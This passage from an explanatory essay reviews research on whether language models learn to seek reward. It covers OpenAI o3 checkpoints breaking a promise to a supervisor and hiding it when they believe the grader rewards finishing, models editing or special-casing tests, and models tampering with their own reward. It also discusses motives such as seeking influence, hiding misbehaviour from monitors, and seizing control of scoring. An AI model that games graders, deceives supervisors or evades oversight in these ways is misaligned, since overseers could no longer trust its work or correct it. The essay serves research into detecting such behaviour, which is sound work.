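| CoastRunners | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| CoinRun | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Pull requests, shorter scenario | Depends on whether captive programmers' merges count | Inner, or ambiguous if the system's reasons matter | Unclear |
| Pull requests, longer scenario | Depends on whether captive programmers' merges count | Inner, or outer if the system's reasons matter | Unclear |
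| InstructGPT | Depends on whether labellers would have preferred a refusal | Depends on how labellers scored harmful answers | Unclear, possibly both |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Outer if the reward model is the stated objective | Outer if the reward model gives the feedback | Faulty reward model, perhaps trained on sensible choices |

The agreement in the first two rows is a good reason to keep using those experiments, but it is incomplete because the post about outer failures would still put CoinRun in the other category. A programmed reward determines what the agent would have scored in a new situation, but people still have to agree on whether the choice of training levels is part of the objective.

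Shah's advice was to stop sorting arbitrary failures this way and to use the distinction, if at all, for planning how to build a safe system. That goes a little too far for anyone who wants to use failures as evidence, because a label can still be informative if researchers settle several things before they see the result:

- They should specify the stated objective, which could be code, a reward model, the labellers' judgments or the written instructions.
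- They should decide how to apply that objective outside training, for instance whether approval that a system obtains by force counts as approval.
- They should say whether good feedback has to reward good reasons as well as good outputs, and how many errors they will tolerate.
- They should keep the training rewards, and find out what alternative behaviour would have earned.

Before testing a model like InstructGPT, researchers could show labellers a sample of harmful questions under the original training instructions and ask them to choose between a refusal and a full answer. The researchers would also set the share of refusals that counts as a clear preference. The labellers' choices would not reveal what caused the model's behaviour, but they would prevent anyone from choosing the failure's category to suit the result. The researchers would also need the feedback on similar questions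 in the training data to find out what the model had learned from.

Even if researchers agreed on how to categorize a failure, they would still have to state how probable each result is under each version of the risk argument. For example, almost everyone agrees that the boat's circling in CoastRunners is an outer failure, but it fits both versions about equally well.

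## Whether language models pursue the reward itself

The two versions of the risk argument also become similar if a language model learns to seek reward by aiming to please its grader, the process that scores its outputs. The model would get its goal from training, as in the learned-goal version, but would behave like the maximizer in the misspecified-objective version.

### How a learned goal can look like a stated one

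Suppose a company trains a language model on many kinds of programming task and scores each program by running tests. The model could learn a separate aim for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader checks and aim for that. The second approach works on every task, including those with faulty tests. A model with this aim would also exploit flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training, which is how Omohundro and Bostrom expected a machine with a badly written objective to behave.

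Unlike an agent whose objective is written in code, the model has to find out or guess what scores well. Someone could therefore change its behaviour by misleading it about the grader, without altering the reward function.

Evidence that a model seeks reward does little to favour one version of the argument over the other. For language models, the misspecified-objective version depends on reward-seeking, while the learned-goal version treats it as one of many possible goals. Suppose a test result has a probability of 0.9 if a model seeks reward and 0.1 if it has some other goal. If the learned-goal version gives reward-seeking a weight of 30%, it gives the result a probability of

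0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34,

and the likelihood ratio in favour of the misspecified-objective version is 0.9 / 0.34, or about 2.6. With a weight of 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2. These figures are invented, but they show that the two versions make nearly the same prediction if reward-seeking is the goal that training is most likely to produce.

Even a perfect grader would not make a reward-seeker safe. The system would behave well wherever it expected to be graded, but Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing would make it act as its developers intended when no grader is present.

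### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The CoinRun result could not rule out that the agent was seeking reward and wrongly believed it lay to the right, because the researchers did not control what the agent believed. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, do control this. They give two copies of a language model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and compare how the copies behave. The copies should behave differently only if the model seeks reward.

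They change the model's belief by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. Another language model writes about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief is true. The first model then learns to predict these documents. They describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on this information, because if they did, the model might just imitate that system.

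Most of the experiments use three choices of style in Python, a programming language:

- building a list with a loop or with a list comprehension, a more compact form;
- putting text in single or double quotation marks;
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop.

Neither option in each pair is more correct, so the model has little reason of its own to switch.

Preliminary experiments failed because the documents described only one authority's preference. Højmark and colleagues had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read about a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must want compliance with the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that learns of a grader's preference could similarly assume that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

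The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy reads the reverse. Let G be the grader, D the opposing authority, f a style and ¬f its alternative. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

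A positive result means the model follows the grader. For example, if the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. If reading about comprehensions made both copies use them more, that general increase would cancel out. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to the logarithm of its odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit.

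The opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership, or the fictional European law, which served as a control because it would have little relevance to a model writing code. Each side had the same number of documents and almost the same amount of text.

### Models with a known loyalty

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One copy was trained on examples in which the model served the grader, another on examples in which it served the user, and the third on examples in which it served OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. For instance, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the copy trained to serve the grader showed an 81-point gap in favour of the grader over users.

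The results for the user-pleasing copy were less clear. On three other coding evaluations, it slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the copy than to the method, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they trained it and learned loyalty to the user least well. Training still moved the model towards users on all four evaluations.

This check shows that the measure can detect a change in loyalty. However, its zero point may be off, because a model that the researchers had trained to serve users still scored as favoring the grader. The measure therefore supports comparisons between two versions of a model better than claims that any one model is or is not a reward-seeker.

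### The grader's influence during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's capabilities, and none had received safety training, so the results do not describe the model OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

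Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest in all three comparisons with another authority. Højmark and colleagues put the probability of an increase at 1.000 (rounded) in each. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about.

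Results varied across individual evaluations. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but in an evaluation that combined coding with a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users had probably shrunk (the probability that it had grown was 0.171).

The published probabilities account for chance in the models' answers but not for differences between fine-tuning runs. For each pair of authorities, the average at a checkpoint comes from six fine-tuned copies, and the same six were used in all 14 evaluations. Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates were within 4 points of one another. This is reassuring, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents, and all five used an earlier version of the method. The trend also comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

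If the increase is real, it is evidence of a learned goal of seeking reward, or at least of a growing tendency to seek it. Separate coding habits would not explain why a model changes its quotation marks to match a grader's preference.

### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the model's honesty depended on the grader. The model is given a coding task that requires a restricted file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. It can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish.

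One copy of each checkpoint received text in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy received text with these two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 runs. The last column is calculated from the rounded rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
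|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. If it had been following the leadership, the two rates would have been reversed. If it had aimed only to finish its tasks, it would have broken the promise about equally often in both cases. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single fine-tuned copy.

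The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning it on the claim that the grader rewards finishing did not make it more dishonest. Its behavior changed greatly when the claim was that the grader rewards honesty. This fits a reward-seeker that already expected to be scored on finishing, as it probably had been in much of its training.

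In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail. It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user. The model's reasons are less clear in most of the runs, but the difference between the two copies does not depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

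The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid a bad outcome. In both, the behaviour changed with the grader's supposed preference, so it is hard to explain as a fixed habit of cheating.

### Could the fine-tuning have caused the effect?

Comparing two copies removes any change in behavior that the documents cause equally in both, such as a general shift toward honesty. But thousands of documents about what graders reward might turn an indifferent model into a reward-seeker, and the comparison would not remove that effect. The two copies would then pursue opposite styles, and the gap the researchers measured would come from reward-seeking that the original model did not have.

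The documents did not have this effect on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had an average gap of only 2 points in the grader's favour on comprehensions. The early and late o3 checkpoints were also given the same documents, so the documents alone cannot explain the difference between them. Reinforcement learning may have made the late checkpoint easier to turn into a reward-seeker without having already made it one.

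The o3 checkpoints showed some reward-seeking without any fine-tuning. On evaluations designed to elicit it, the early and late checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. In one case, the late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The tendency therefore probably existed before the fine-tuning, though these rates do not show that it grew during training.

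Researchers could check this directly by measuring how often a checkpoint follows a grading script it finds in its workspace, before and after the fine-tuning. If the rate rose, the documents would have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated tasks.

A second worry is that the models may not have been choosing between two authorities. In their written reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preference but hardly ever the users' or the leadership's. A model that did not recall that users wanted loops could have assumed that they shared the grader's preference for comprehensions. Giving the authorities conflicting preferences was meant to rule out this explanation, but it can do so only if both preferences influence the model during the task.

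One of the published documents describes graders who treat Python comprehensions as a sign of expertise, so a model that aimed only to write expert code might follow their preference. This explanation works less well for the broken promises, where finishing the task meant deceiving a supervisor and the selected transcript shows the model recalling both sides.

The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one authority's preference. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. But on the ten evaluations they added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs. A tendency to think about graders may also be part of being a reward-seeker, so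 it is not clear that the researchers should control for it.

Several simpler explanations fit the results less well. The trend remained when the researchers compared runs with similar amounts of reasoning, included garbled answers or used plain rates instead of log-odds. They had not tested whether a model that became better at programming would pay more attention to any authority connected with code. They suggest a test in which the grader conflicts with Python's official style guide. This would be useful because a skilled programmer has reason to follow the guide even if nobody is scoring the code.

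The models also seem to have believed the documents. Automated checks of about 80,000 samples, followed by a manual review of the most suspicious, found one in which a model considered that the information might be a trick. The search would have missed any doubts that a model did not write down. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

The fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the whole effect, especially the 78-point gap in promise-breaking, but it may well have made the gaps larger than they would be in models that formed the same beliefs naturally.

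### Telling the model directly

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, both o3 checkpoints again sided with the grader, but the late one did so no more consistently than the early one. In some versions of the test, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other tests that also used the prompt or the workspace were also inconclusive. The early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

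The researchers think this happens because the models suspect they are being tested. An open conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test, and a model may respond to what it thinks the real evaluator wants. In one case, a model chose the user's side because it expected graders to reward that choice. The test would count this answer as loyalty to the user, even though the model was seeking reward.

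Small changes to the prompt can reverse the results, as they did for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the model favoured the grader over the leadership by 19 points and over users by 40. After the researchers added a one-line prefix that encourages models to think about being tested, it favoured the leadership over the grader by 9 points and users over the grader by 5.

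This explanation is plausible, and the late checkpoint did reason more about being evaluated. It was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps. But Højmark and colleagues reject the prompt results partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase and measured an increase with the fine-tuning method. Someone without that expectation could conclude that the two methods disagree. Both methods support the claim that these checkpoints seek reward to some degree, but the evidence that this tendency grew during o3's training comes mainly from the fine-tuning.

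### A broad goal or a set of tricks

A model can exploit its grader without having reward as a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests so that the computer skips them. The model may do this without considering what the grader rewards. Conversely, a reward-seeker may do honest work if it expects honest work to score best. Exploit rates alone therefore cannot show whether a model is seeking reward.

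Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, allowed a better comparison. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to each trained model and its original version. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions.

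| Model | Before training that rewarded exploits | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and editing tests gives a model no reason to change how it builds lists. The large increase in gpt-oss-120b is therefore better evidence of a broad goal of satisfying the grader than of a narrow habit of exploiting. It is also consistent with Redwood's impression that this model picked up reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

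Kimi K2.5's results are harder to interpret. It had learned to exploit its tests but responded only slightly to the grader's supposed preferences, as we would expect if it had mostly learned a specific exploit. But the documents described an OpenAI grader, and a model from another company may not have treated that grader as its own.

The fine-tuning also seems to have affected how gpt-oss-120b cheated. The fine-tuned model edited the test file in only 2% of runs, no more often than the original. But it passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original, by writing special cases into its solutions. This is a reason to take possible side effects seriously, even though the model still tended to exploit the tests.

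An earlier Anthropic experiment tested more directly whether a model had learned a broad goal or a set of tricks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other 5, which it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

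A goal of doing whatever reward models score highly predicts the model's behaviour on the held-out errors, because the model believed that reward models would score those errors highly too. Forty-seven separate habits would not predict it, since a habit has to come from practice. This is the same kind of evidence as an agent pulling a lever for points when no lever had ever earned it any. The held-out errors resembled the practised ones, though, so a somewhat narrower goal of using known scoring errors would also fit.

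The model's behaviour shows that a general goal can lead a model to act in a new way when it acquires a new belief. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a goal, because the researchers deliberately created one so that other teams could try to uncover it. The o3 checkpoints are more relevant to that question, since OpenAI trained them for capability and not to seek reward.

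*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study, is an early example of exploits spreading. Models trained on a series of increasingly serious exploits went on, in a small share of runs, to alter their own reward. This could come from a goal of getting reward or from a general habit of taking shortcuts that training had gradually strengthened. The study did not vary what the models believed about their reward, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

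More recently, researchers have looked for signs of reward-seeking inside models. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Højmark and colleagues caution that being aware of a grader is not the same as pursuing its approval. The Fable 5 experiment shows more than awareness, because the representation affected what the model did, but it does not show whether the model wanted reward or used its idea of a grader as a guide to good work.

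### Reward, return and influence

"Seeking reward" could refer to several different goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places these in a wider family of motives that make a system likely to survive training. Training selects systems for deployment partly by their reward, so a system might aim for the reward itself, for the reinforcement the reward gives its actions, or for deployment. Each goal is simple and applies to every task, and a system with any of them could do well in training.

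The first type pursues the highest total reward in the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used to update its parameters, it would use the bug even if the tests failed and the recorded score stayed low. To detect it, developers could offer it real control over its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Since it pursues only the current episode's reward, it should accept even if the developers would then never deploy it. But it might treat the offer as fake, especially if developers had previously trained it on similar tests.

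The second type wants the highest return for its current action. In reinforcement learning, the return at time t is the sum of later rewards, each discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent can have 1 point now or 1.05 points one step later. An agent that wants the highest total reward for the episode waits. An agent that wants the highest discounted return takes the point now, because the later reward is worth only 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945. If a language model receives a single reward at the end and there is no discounting, both goals lead to the same actions, so we could not tell from ordinary training which one the model had learned.

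The third type pursues influence over how the deployed system behaves, and will give up reward to get it. It has a reason to refuse control over its own reward if accepting would stop developers from deploying it, so it is harder to detect than the first type. Redwood Research warns that training away visible reward-seeking could favour this goal, or a hidden long-term one, because systems with those goals would be better at passing the tests.

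The two motives also predict different behaviour when a model monitors another copy of itself. A model that wants reward for its own episode should report the copy's misbehaviour, because it gains nothing by staying silent and might lose reward if the developers find out. A model that wants influence in deployment may stay silent, since reporting the copy could lead developers to withdraw them both.

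The danger from an episode-reward-seeker depends partly on how long it thinks an episode lasts. If the developers score it after a short task, it has little time to take control of anything, but if it regards its entire deployment as one episode, it could secure a high reward by seizing control. The result would resemble the catastrophe in the misspecified-objective version, and even a perfectly accurate grader might not prevent it if the system could take over the scoring.

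Redwood Research does not count a habit of hard-coding answers as one of these motives. It considers such habits less dangerous because they are less ambitious and may break down in unfamiliar circumstances. Højmark and colleagues' experiments can distinguish a narrow habit from these motives, but not the motives from one another. A model that pursued reward for its own sake and one that pursued influence would both follow the grader as long as they expected high scores to keep them in use.

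Researchers could adapt the method by changing what a model believes about the consequences of a high score. One copy would read that developers deploy the highest-scoring models, and another would read that developers retire those models. A model that pursues only reward should try equally hard in both cases, while one that aims to stay in use should score worse if it believes that high scores lead to retirement.
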